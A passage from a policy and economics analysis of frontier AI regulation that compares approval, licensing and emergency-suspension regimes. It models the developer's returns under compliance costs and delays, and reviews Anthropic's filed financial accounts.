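| Compulsory review without a veto | OpenAI's blueprint | Until a deadline | Developer may release |
| Review with binding recommendations | American AI Security Act | 30 or 60 days, plus any changes the NSA recommends | Developer may release after the deadline |
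| Court order | Anthropic's draft bill | None, unless a judge intervenes | Developer may release |
| Emergency order | FRONTIER Act | None, unless the Secretary intervenes | Developer may release |
| Licence | A rule like that for new medicines | No fixed limit | Developer must wait |

### What a licence needs in order to work

People who call for a licence often ask for "an FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before they can be sold. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what that would take. It defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a company to run tests before taking a further step, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take it. This definition excludes regimes in which the regulator can require tests but cannot refuse the release, as in OpenAI's blueprint, and those in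 which it can refuse but has no test results on which to base the decision.

The combination has effects that neither power has alone. A company that needs approval will follow the regulator's wishes on which tests to run and how to run them, and will usually test more than it would have chosen to. It will also want to keep the regulator's trust, because its future profits depend on products that still need approval. A frontier developer that releases a new model every few months would have a strong incentive to keep that trust.

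Carpenter and Ezell then find that frontier AI lacks much of what makes the system work for medicines. A drug's molecule stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so evidence from thousands of patients can be combined. But a model changes whenever somebody fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools, and the regulator must decide each time whether the old evidence still applies. The last company to change the model may be a customer that knows little about how the developer trained it.

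The dangers of an AI model are also harder to list than those of a drug. Drug regulators know that many medicines harm the liver and have established ways to measure this damage. Evaluators of a model may be unable to estimate a danger's probability, or may not have thought of the danger at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, in which supervisors did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

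A regulator must also be able to see what companies are doing. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and nothing similar exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles to get what it asks for once a product is on sale. A study cited by Carpenter and Ezell found that companies had made 85 commitments to do further research on drugs approved in 2008 and had fulfilled only 26 of them five years later.

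Finally, an unreleased model could still do harm if someone stole it, whereas an abandoned drug poses almost no risk. A rule that applies only from release would come too late to prevent the theft.

These objections do not apply equally to all models. Carpenter and Ezell note that very large training runs are hard to hide and that high costs may keep the number of developers small. Both conditions still hold at the top of the market, so to that extent it looks feasible to license the first few models with a new dangerous ability. They do not hold for distilled copies or modified open-weight models. Even for the largest developers' models, there are no reliable signs of danger, and Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the most important obstacle.

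Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, because regulators can learn. US drug law began in 1906 with a power to remove dangerous products from sale. Congress added a review before sale in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. In 1962 it added a requirement to prove effectiveness. By this comparison, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders belong to the first stage. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that waiting for experience to show what is needed is risky, because a country may not recover from the most severe AI disaster.

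### A gate before training and a gate before release

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes a detailed licence design, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The licence would apply only to models above a high compute threshold and would involve two approval stages.

The first gate comes before training. The developer describes the model it plans to build, its timetable, the abilities it expects the model to gain during training, and its safety and security measures. Training may begin once the regulator has checked these measures and authorised it. During training, the regulator writes a list of specific requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to demonstrate each one. At the second gate, the regulator checks the results. If they satisfy every requirement, it issues a "deployment card", which sets out how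 the developer may offer the model and which precautions must continue.

An early start means the regulator learns months before the launch if tests on partly trained versions show abilities well beyond the developer's forecast. Before spending all the money, the developer learns what it must prove. A refusal at the first gate would also cost the developer far less than one at the second, when it has already spent most of the money.

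Salvador lists five difficulties. A developer might use a model without permission, particularly inside the company, where nobody outside would notice. The regulator has to write a complete list of what makes a model safe enough, and somebody has to devise experiments that reliably demonstrate each item. A compute threshold may draw harmless models into the process. The procedure must not slow American developers more than necessary. Salvador wants work to start at once on test methods, release conditions and tracking the use of computing power, because a licence would depend on all three.

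The second and third difficulties seem the most serious. Aircraft engineers can specify the load a wing must bear and then test a wing until it breaks. Nobody can yet write an equivalent requirement for keeping an AI model under its developer's control. AI regulators would also be under pressure to rely on developers' staff, as aviation regulators have been. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

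### Releasing a dangerous model or holding back a good one

An authority that decides on releases can mistakenly approve a dangerous model or refuse a safe one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe model would bring society $10 billion in benefits and a dangerous one would cause $90 billion in harm. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it is better than refusing it when 10 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 90 × *p*, that is, when *p* is below 10 percent.

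A review is a third choice. If it takes a month and the benefits would arrive evenly over a year, the wait loses a twelfth of them. As in the earlier example of test errors, the review catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. No flagged model is ever released. The table gives the expected net benefit in billions of dollars.

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Release at once | Review for a month | Refuse |
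|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 8.2 | 0 |

The review is worthwhile in the first case but wasteful in the second, where nearly all the models it stops or delays are harmless. It breaks even when the probability that a model is dangerous is about 2.4 percent, or about 0.24 percent if a dangerous model would do $900 billion in harm. People who agree about how often tests fail may therefore still disagree about approval because they expect different worst cases. The example also understates the review's value, since a developer would normally fix a flagged model and release it later.

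Officials may worry more about approving a harmful product than about refusing a beneficial one. When an approved product kills people, the victims can be identified and the regulator gets the blame. People who would have benefited from a refused product seldom know it. This pushes regulators towards refusal, but in AI, large companies with political influence and fear that another country will take the lead also push them towards approval.

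The choice also changes if the authority can correct a bad approval later. In their 2022 paper *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani model a society that first learns about a product through costly tests, then decides whether to introduce it, and keeps learning while people use it. Regulators have three tools: approval beforehand, withdrawal afterwards, and liability, which makes the company pay for harm. In their model, approval should be lenient wherever regulators use it. Activities that bring large benefits to people outside the company should be exempt from liability, because the threat of damages would discourage too many of them. For activities with small outside benefits, liability usefully discourages companies from experimenting too much.

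Lenient approval makes sense when use reveals problems gradually and the authority can then withdraw the product. A hosted model that tends to give bad medical advice meets both conditions. A model that helps someone start an epidemic fails the first, because the epidemic may be the earliest clear evidence of the problem, and an open-weight model fails the second, because nobody can withdraw it. The theory therefore supports a light check for most hosted models and a stricter one where the harm or the release is irreversible.

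In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 working paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that neither approval nor compulsory testing is enough to produce the best outcome for society when the harm an algorithm might do to others is very uncertain. A yes-or-no decision about a finished product does little to influence which product the developer chooses to build.

Suppose a developer can build either a cautious model or an ambitious one. The cautious model would earn a profit of $2 billion, bring other people $4.5 billion in benefits and cause $0.5 billion in expected harm, for a net benefit of $6 billion. The ambitious model would earn $3 billion, bring others the same benefits and cause $4 billion in expected harm, for a net benefit of $3.5 billion. The developer builds the ambitious model because it earns more. A regulator that sees only that model will approve it because its net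 benefit is positive, even though the cautious model would have been worth $2.5 billion more to society.

A developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to earn 1.5 from the cautious model and lose 1 on the ambitious one, so it would build the cautious one. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If the ambitious model's harm of 4 consists of a 1 percent chance of a $400 billion disaster, and the company could pay only $100 billion, its expected payment is 1. It would then expect to earn 2 from the ambitious model, and would build that one again. Testing can catch a dangerous model before it causes harm that the company can't pay for. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that when testing is cheap, compulsory tests combined with liability come close to the best outcome, even if companies can't pay for all the harm.

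This is a reason to be wary of laws that offer protection from lawsuits in exchange for an approval. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers in this way, letting injured people sue them over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. Without some protection, few firms might agree to assess a product that could do $100 billion in harm, but a verifier with little to fear from lawsuits has less reason to assess it carefully. The threat of losing its licence would have to supply the missing incentive.

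### Objections to a government decision

Critics of approval worry most about delay. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, writes that developers release new models within months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. No current proposal in Congress would take nearly that long, and a review can run alongside the developer's own tests. If a developer needs six weeks to test a finished model and the NSA reviews the same version in 30 days, the review adds no delay. If the NSA takes 60 days, it adds 18. The tests and the review can overlap only if the developer stops changing the model early enough, which it may be reluctant to do, and any changes the NSA recommends take further time. Castro's objection is much stronger against a licence that sets no deadline for the review.

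Castro also argues that approval would politicise technical decisions. He says Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have gone differently if the government could have held up every model the company wanted to sell. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise expects an approval agency to punish companies that are out of favour and to end up serving the interests of the largest companies.

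The best reply comes from the Cato Institute's account of 2026. Cato opposes licensing but considers that summer's informal pressure worse in some respects, because nobody knew what made a model too dangerous or how a company could appeal. A statute can at least require published reasons and a hearing. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, explain any redactions, and inform Congress of every order within three days.

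These protections have gaps. Until a final order followed, a developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. A Secretary who wanted to hurt a company could therefore stop its newest model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, though not repeatedly on the same facts. An administration could also restrict a model on some other ground, such as foreign policy, and argue that the exclusivity clause does not apply. Anthropic's draft protects better against favouritism because a judge has to agree first, but a dangerous model stays in use while the judge considers the request.

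Castro's comparison of AI models with speech raises a constitutional problem for approval laws, because US law generally punishes harmful publications afterwards rather than requiring permission beforehand. The comparison is more convincing for a model's written answers than for an agent that breaks into a computer network, and courts might well treat the two differently. An approval law would face a lawsuit on this point.

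A government may also lack enough staff to review models. A shortage of reviewers would delay releases under a licence, perhaps for months, while the American AI Security Act would let models be released without a completed review. Congress can reduce the problem by requiring review only for models that are clearly more capable than those already approved. Castro's alternative is to give CAISI more money for voluntary testing and to repair the insecure software that makes hacking easy. Both would be useful with or without an approval requirement, but better software would not help against biological weapons, and voluntary testing gives the government no way to compel a developer that refuses to take part.

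A rule about release also doesn't prevent harm before release. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation, when no release decision was pending. Requiring approval for release might make internal risks worse, because a developer waiting for approval can keep using the model to write code and build its successor. Salvador's first gate would address these risks, as would the FRONTIER Act's power over internal use, but both depend on the government finding out what is happening inside the company.

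### A danger discovered after a week

Suppose a hosted model has passed every required review and goes on sale. On day 7, a researcher finds a way, missed by every test, to make it attack the control systems of water plants. No criminal is known to have used the method yet. A responsible developer would block the requests within hours, perhaps by switching off part of the service. The legal powers matter if the developer disagrees about the danger or cannot find a fix.

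| Regime | What the government could do | When the model would have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, voluntary access or OpenAI's blueprint | Ask the developer to act | When the developer agrees |
| American AI Security Act | Review the model again if the developer substantially modifies it | When the developer agrees |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Ask a judge for a suspension | When the judge orders it |
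| FRONTIER Act | Issue a provisional order | On receipt of the order |
| EU AI Act | Require a restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93 | By the date the Commission sets |
| Licence with continuing conditions | Suspend or change the licence | When the regulator decides |

If the Secretary of Commerce served a provisional order on day 8, it could last until day 53. A final order issued on day 53 would run until day 143. The developer could apply to have the order lifted as soon as it had a fix, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. A narrower order could leave the model on sale but disable its hacking abilities for unvetted customers.

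All this applies only if the danger is large enough. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft would allow a suspension if an attack were likely to cause $200 million in damage and hurt no one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, observes that developers would have to report many incidents that harmed nobody, while the government could act only on very large risks. The researcher's discovery might not even count as an incident, because nobody has stolen the weights or suffered harm, and the model has neither escaped control nor deceived its developer. Only the largest developers would have a licensed verifier with a duty to raise the alarm about an imminent catastrophe.

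The American AI Security Act could delay a safety fix. If retraining the model to refuse such requests counted as a substantial modification, the developer would have to submit the new version and might wait 60 days to release it, while the flawed version stayed on sale. An exception for urgent safety fixes would solve this.

If the developer had published the weights, none of these powers would achieve much by day 7. A FRONTIER Act order would also cover modified versions and later models trained on the original's answers, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them. Anyone else who had downloaded the model in the first week could keep using it. For an open-weight model, the government's only real chance to prevent the harm is before release, and in this case the review had already missed it.

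## The argument that these duties lower the return on more capable models

The complaint about delay belongs to a broader economic argument against all of these duties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an early version from 2021, when the Center for Data Innovation predicted that the EU's AI Act would add "overhead on all AI spending" and cost the economy investment. Applied to frontier models, the argument has four premises:

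1. Evaluation, security, documentation and approval duties add cost, delay or a chance that a model never goes on sale.
2. These burdens grow as models become more capable.
3. The developer cannot pass them on to its customers.
4. Nothing the developer gains from the rules makes up for them.

Conclusion: each further gain in capability earns less, so developers invest less in it.

All four premises are partly true. How much follows from them depends on amounts, and a simple formula makes the amounts easier to compare.

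### What the next model is worth

The value of a more capable model to its developer, V, over and above what the current one would earn, is

V = p × m / (k + r) × e^(−(k + r)d) − K − C

| Symbol | Meaning | Duties that change it |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the model ever goes on sale | A licence that an authority can refuse |
| m | Extra profit per year at launch, compared with selling the current model, before development costs | Monitoring, which adds to the cost of every answer |
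| k | Yearly rate at which rivals erode that extra profit | None directly |
| r | Discount rate, which makes later profits worth less than earlier ones | None directly |
| d | Delay in years | Reviews before release |
| K | Cost of developing the model | Strict security, if it slows researchers |
| C | Cost of compliance | Tests, audits, reports, security |

The extra profit starts at m a year and shrinks at the rate k. Discounted at the rate r, it totals m / (k + r) over the model's whole life. The exponential term is the share that remains if sales start d years late. It assumes that rivals improve on schedule whatever happens to this developer, so a late launch loses the first and most profitable days and gains nothing at the end. K and C are separate terms because the developer pays them even if the model never sells.

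Developers earn the extra profit because customers will pay more for a better model. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) assumes the price per token rises with quality because a better model can do more kinds of work, though each improvement may add less than the last.

As an invented example, suppose a model costs $4 billion to develop and would earn an extra $10 billion a year at launch. If this margin halves every 26 weeks and the discount rate is 15 percent a year, the model's gross value, before K and C, is about $6.5 billion.

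| Case | Gross value, $ billion | V, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| No duties | 6.49 | 2.49 |
| Compliance cost of $100 million | 6.49 | 2.39 |
| The same cost and a 30-day delay that rivals escape | 5.72 | 1.62 |
| The same cost and a 30-day delay that all rivals share | 6.41 | 2.31 |
| The same cost and a 5 percent chance of permanent refusal | 6.17 | 2.07 |

A delay that rivals avoid reduces the developer's return far more than the compliance bill does. The first day of delay costs one day's profit at the launch rate, about $27 million in this example, so four days cost more than the entire $100 million compliance bill. Because development costs stay the same, losing 12 percent of gross value reduces what the developer keeps after those costs by about a third.

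Most of the binding rules described so far affect only C. The EU Code can also add delay if its evaluations do not fit the developer's schedule, and the American AI Security Act's review would add to d directly. Under the FRONTIER Act, a 135-day suspension starting on release day would reduce gross value by about 43 percent in this example, but if the chance of such an order is 1 percent, the expected loss is about 0.4 percent.

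### How fast rivals erode the profit

The cost of a delay, as a share of gross value, depends mainly on k, which developers don't publish. The table applies the same formula to several guesses at k.

| Extra profit halves every | 30-day delay | 60-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 35% | 58% |
| 4 months | 17% | 31% |
| 26 weeks | 12% | 22% |
| 1.1 years | 6% | 12% |
| Any rate, if all rivals wait equally | 1% | 2% |

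The seven-week figure comes from Epoch AI, which tracks how long each model stays at the top of an index that combines more than 50 tests. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Another 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay was about seven weeks.

This measures test scores, and profits probably last longer. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and customers won't cancel a contract because another model scored a point higher. Sometimes the new leader comes from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 displaced o1-mini after 96 days. If extra profit halved every seven weeks, the developer in the example would need a launch margin of about $22 billion a year to recover its $4.1 billion. Companies that keep spending on this scale must expect either a slower decline or a reward that the formula leaves out, such as a strong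 position in a much larger market later.

A delay costs less in dollars when erosion is faster. With a launch margin of $10 billion, a 30-day delay costs about $0.67 billion at the seven-week rate and $0.77 billion at the 26-week rate. The seven-week loss is a larger percentage of the model's value because the model was worth less to begin with.

The four months are Epoch AI's estimate of how far the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on the same index since January 2026. An open-weight rival forces prices down because anyone with the hardware can sell access to it. Prices have fallen more slowly than either lag suggests. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the price per token halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, with no clear decline for flagships. But prices are an imperfect guide to k, because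 they fall partly as models become cheaper to run, which needn't hurt profits, and because the study follows a whole class of models, while k describes a single model.

Customers switch quickly when they can. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models, found that capable new open models could win significant usage within weeks, and attributes this to the ease of switching. OpenRouter's users can probably switch more easily than a bank that has spent months testing one model. A shortage of chips also protects sellers. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical model of the market, suppliers keep their markups even under intense price competition because none has enough computing capacity to serve every customer.

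Growth in demand can also hide a large loss of market share. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that the four leading US laboratories' share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 64 to 23 percent, while their own traffic rose from 0.34 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week. Token counts don't measure revenue, and several generations of models contributed to the total. Still, a developer that loses most of its share of a market growing this fast may earn more than before.

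The 26-week row therefore seems a more reasonable guide than the seven-week row, though neither comes from any company's accounts. The bottom row, where every rival waits as long, matters more than the choice between them. In that case launches keep their order, and the developer loses only a month's interest.

Only the time that the duty adds counts as d. In the earlier example, a 60-day NSA review overlaps with the developer's own tests and adds only 18 days, so it costs 7 percent of gross value at the 26-week rate instead of 22 percent. Some developers also hold models back by choice. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), revised from a 2023 working paper, cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give its Mythos model to a restricted group first. A law that required the same restriction would have added no further delay.

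### Whether the burden grows with capability

A cost that is the same for every covered model does not make a more capable one less attractive to build. A developer that already spends $100 million a year on audits, reports and a secure data centre will pay that whether its next model is modest or ambitious, so the cost does not affect the choice between them. It matters only to a company that would not be covered unless it built the more capable model, or whose whole business is close to unprofitable.

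The same holds for how much a developer spends. Suppose a model's gross value grows with the square root of its budget, so quadrupling the budget doubles the value. A delay that takes 12 percent off gross value at every budget then cuts the most profitable budget by about 22 percent (1 − 0.88²). A delay shared by all rivals, which takes about 1.2 percent off gross value, cuts that budget by 2.4 percent. A flat cost leaves the most profitable budget unchanged if the project is still worth doing. The argument therefore applies to delays, refusals and costs that rise with the model's size or ability, but much less to ordinary paperwork.

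Some costs do rise with capability, such as the longer safety case needed for a model that helps novices with biology. More capable models can also face longer delays. The EU Code lets developers skip external evaluation for a model no riskier than an accepted one, so a modest upgrade may reach customers sooner than a large one. Suppose the developer in the example could instead make a small upgrade worth $1 billion after all costs, with no review. If review delayed the more capable model by 30 days, that model would still be worth $1.62 billion, and the developer would choose it. With a 60-day delay it would be worth only $0.94 billion, and the developer would make the small upgrade.

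*Power Couple?* (2026), which models AI development and energy supply, finds that developers who share a market with rivals earn less from additional capability and respond more strongly to energy costs. Competition would presumably also make them more sensitive to compliance costs that rise with capability. When the potential market is very large, however, demand still has the most influence on developers' decisions, and most investors in frontier AI expect such a market.

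### The incentive just below a threshold

Compliance costs jump at a threshold. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is almost as capable as one just above the European threshold, but its developer has none of the extra duties unless the Commission designates the model.

Suppose crossing the threshold costs a developer $20 million. The developer will cross only if the model it would prefer to build earns over $20 million more than one just below the threshold, after the extra training cost. This jump in cost therefore influences only companies whose preferred model lies slightly above the threshold. The leading developers passed the European threshold long ago, and their spending is far above the FRONTIER Act's financial tiers, so the jump no longer affects their decisions to build better models. It could hold back a challenger, which would then put less pressure on the leaders' prices.

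A developer may also have other reasons for training a model with slightly less compute than a threshold. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 3 percent below the European threshold. The estimate could easily be wrong by more than 3 percent, and it does not show why DeepSeek chose that amount of compute.

### Investing before the rules are settled

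Developers in the United States don't know which duties they will face in a year. The FRONTIER Act's text is changing, including its treatment of state laws. This uncertainty can reduce investment even if the average outcome is acceptable, because a company that waits can avoid spending money it would later regret.

Suppose a developer can spend $4 billion now on a model that will have a gross value of $6.5 billion under a light law and $3 billion under a strict one. Congress will choose in six months, and both outcomes are equally likely. Building now has an expected net value of $0.75 billion, but waiting is worth more because the developer can then build only if the light law passes. Waiting gives it an even chance of a $2.5 billion net gain, which is worth about $1.16 billion today after six months' discounting.

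This holds only if the opportunity is still there in six months. If rivals halve the model's value in the meantime, it is worth at most $3.25 billion, less than it costs to build. The chance to wait is then worth nothing, so the developer builds now. Competition therefore makes voluntary delay unattractive for the same reason it makes compulsory delay expensive. A developer that waits could aim for a better model, however, so the value of waiting in real cases lies between these two extremes. Uncertain rules should discourage investment more in projects whose value lasts, such as a data centre that will earn money for years, than in a model that has to reach the market before a rival's.

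Certainty about the rules does not always encourage investment, and an industry that asks for clear rules usually wants them to be mild too. If everyone knew that the strict law would pass, the developer in the example would not build, because the $3 billion it would earn would not cover the $4 billion cost.

### Models that stay inside the company

The formula includes only sales. It omits the value of internal use, which a duty that begins at release does not reduce. If the company expects its best models to be worth most as research tools, a longer wait before sale lowers its return by less than shown in the table of delays.

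A rule that covers only released models could shift investment towards internal ones. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer that keeps its largest model internal and sells only a smaller one derived from it, which stays below the threshold. Whether this avoids the duties depends on how thoroughly regulators check unreleased models. California's and New York's reports on internal use narrow this gap, as would the FRONTIER Act's power over internal models. The shift also has a commercial limit, because a company cannot pay for ever larger training runs without eventually selling something.

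### Customers who pay for a safer model

The required safety work might make the product better, so that customers are willing to pay more for it. Tsoy (2026) models this in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, with one AI provider selling access to several competing firms. His example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking.

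The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, for instance by collecting training data on what the model should refuse to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add more safety training, and then they compete for customers. In the basic version, only the agencies suffer losses from accidents, through fines or damage to their reputation. The provider still gains from safety, because a model that causes fewer accidents saves the agencies money, and the provider receives part of that saving through its fee.

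The provider captures only part of the savings, however. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an improvement would save five agencies $2 million each, and the provider can negotiate 40 percent of that. It would earn $4 million of the $10 million saved. If the work costs $6 million, the provider won't do it, although the industry as a whole would be $4 million better off. The agencies could in principle pay for it together, but separate negotiations after the work is done don't produce that result.

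A minimum safety standard can then require the improvement. Tsoy finds that a moderate standard for the provider can raise the combined profits of the provider and its customers, and always does so when the customers are still investing in safety themselves. In the example, the combined gain is $4 million, but the provider, which builds the model, loses $2 million, so the result fully supports neither side of the investment argument. A very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies for safety work would raise both safety and profits, at the taxpayer's expense.

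In Tsoy's model, even a weak standard never reduces total safety investment, whereas *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that it can. Tsoy attributes the difference to that paper's simpler treatment of costs and competition. His result depends on the strong assumptions of a single provider, similar customers, and perfect enforcement. With several providers, an agency could threaten to switch, which would change what each provider can charge.

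More importantly, Tsoy deals with frequent, small errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay to avoid embarrassing its customers, but it has little reason to pay extra for a model that is harder to use for biological weapons, since the victims of an attack would mostly be other people. The laws and bills on frontier models mainly target catastrophic harms, so developers can expect customers to pay the least for safety where the duties are heaviest.

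### An accident that closes the market

Developers also have reason to want rules because a disaster caused by one model could ruin the market for all of them. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which firms gradually adopt a new technology such as AI without knowing whether it will turn out to have very harmful uses. In the case they consider most interesting, the damage after a disaster is so large that firms return to the old technology wherever they can. A developer selling AI to those firms would lose them as customers.

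In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that AI is headed for such a disaster, which would then take 20 years to arrive on average, so the chance in the first year is about 1 percent. The formula adds the yearly chance of disaster to the discount rate, assuming a disaster would end all sales. If a rule halved that chance, a model whose extra profit halves every 26 weeks would gain only 0.3 percent in value, because it would be obsolete long before most possible disasters. A company with steady profits for the foreseeable future would gain about 3 percent.

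This benefit therefore matters little to a manager assessing a single model, but shareholders who expect to own the company for decades should care about it. Three percent would more than offset a 30-day wait if all rivals had to wait too, but not if rivals were exempt. The halving is an invented figure, and the result depends on it almost entirely. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume in their example that half of all sectors could not stop using the technology after a disaster, which would leave the developer with some sales.

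A developer cannot get this protection through its own caution alone, because a competitor's accident would also close the market. Careful companies therefore have a financial reason to support duties that also bind careless ones.

### When society gains less than the developer, or more

Everything so far concerns the developer's own profit. Whether the profit lost to a duty matters depends on how the developer's return compares with the return to society, which can be higher or lower.

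A developer may earn less from a model than the model is worth to society. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, expects competition to leave most of the economic value with the people and businesses that use AI. A duty that stops a harmless and useful model would then cost society more than it costs the developer. But the study also concludes that countries gain mostly from widespread use, so lowering barriers to frontier development is not the main way to get those benefits.

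Acemoglu and Lensman examine the opposite case, in which some of the harm falls on outsiders. In their model, a firm should switch to the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the chance of a disaster, times the chance that the firm's sector could not switch back, times the output lost and damage suffered in all later years. A firm that bears only part of the damage underestimates the loss and switches too early. Sectors can also adopt the technology in a different order from the ideal one. For example, pervasive disinformation might be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy, so one of the most dangerous uses could be among the first adopted.

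Their numerical example assumes that the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, that future output is discounted at 4 percent, and that damage after a disaster would be one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, society should take about 40 years to adopt it everywhere. If it improves by 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster progress justifies slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and because a short delay sacrifices little value when future output counts almost as much as today's.

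The direction of this result is more reliable than the numbers. Acemoglu and Lensman give a formula for a tax that would make firms adopt at the right time. In a sector where the damage would be three times output and firms bear somewhat more than half of it, the tax is about 45 percent of the sector's output at the start if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and more than three times its output if the technology improves by 3.8 percent. A result this sensitive to the growth rate cannot be used to set policy. The conclusion about growth also reverses when the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, in which case faster progress justifies faster adoption, though still in stages.

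Acemoglu and Lensman's argument also gives little support to short pauses in which society only waits to see whether a disaster happens. In the example, 60 days without one lower the estimated risk from 20 percent to about 19.9 percent, so the case for a 60-day review has to rest on what the testers find. Their economic model also concerns how quickly industries adopt AI, whereas the duties on developers concern which AI models are built and sold. The closest policy they recommend is to bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has proved reasonably safe, which would reduce a developer's extra profit m without delaying the release to anyone else.

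They assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely people use the technology. Guerreiro and colleagues, summarising work by the economist Joshua Gans, note that faster adoption can be right if use itself reveals the problems and society can reverse a bad decision. Gans also finds that liability after the event outperforms restrictions in advance in many situations. Liability would spare developers the wait, but a company cannot pay more than it owns.

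Guerreiro and colleagues have become more favourable to approval than they were in 2023. They now assume that developers are more optimistic about the dangers than the rest of society and that the regulator cannot observe how optimistic. A tax on expected harm then fails because the regulator doesn't know how a developer will respond to it. Under these assumptions, the regulator can reach the best outcome by first deciding whether an AI model needs a trial with a limited number of users, then using the results to decide whether to allow a general release. They assume the trial has no fixed cost. They acknowledge that if it had one, some models would be neither tested nor released, and the models developers abandoned would not be the same ones society would choose to abandon.

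## What compliance, delay and suspension have cost AI developers

The costs in the examples above are invented. Anthropic's real accounts became public on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, added third-quarter accounts. OpenAI has pushed its listing to next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026), so its investors do not yet have a comparable document.

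### The accounts of one developer

About $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 came from loans and similar agreements that investors can convert into shares, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). These agreements became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. The net loss is therefore a poor guide to Anthropic's business. The operating result excludes this charge.

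| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | 132% | $6.4 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $10.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $17.5 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives the revenue and operating results for the second and third quarters, and Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026) gives the growth rates. The first-quarter figures are TheWrap's half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

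Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports a bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of the year. Serving customers took $2.38 billion of this, and training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. The second figure is Tom's Hardware's estimate, because Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool and does not disclose the split. Financial Express reports that the computing bill rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, over nine months. The third-quarter bill of nearly $10 billion, mentioned earlier, comes to about $107 million a day.

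### Compliance compared with spending

Tom's Hardware sorts Anthropic's main costs into serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Spending on evaluations, audits and security reviews would be spread among these categories, so anyone estimating it has to start from the work involved.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. The estimate covered uses such as hiring software, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later. Frontier developers have different duties and spend vastly more, so neither the amounts nor the percentages apply to them.

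Suppose instead that a developer employs 50 people on frameworks, reports and audits, at $500,000 each a year, and buys five outside evaluations a year. If each evaluation takes five person-years at $400,000, as in the earlier CAISI example, it costs $2 million. The total is $35 million a year, about what Anthropic spent on computing every eight hours in the third quarter. The table compares this total, and the $100 million used in the earlier examples, with the finances of developers of different sizes.

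| Developer | Yearly amount compared | $35 million bill | $100 million bill |
|---|---|---|---|
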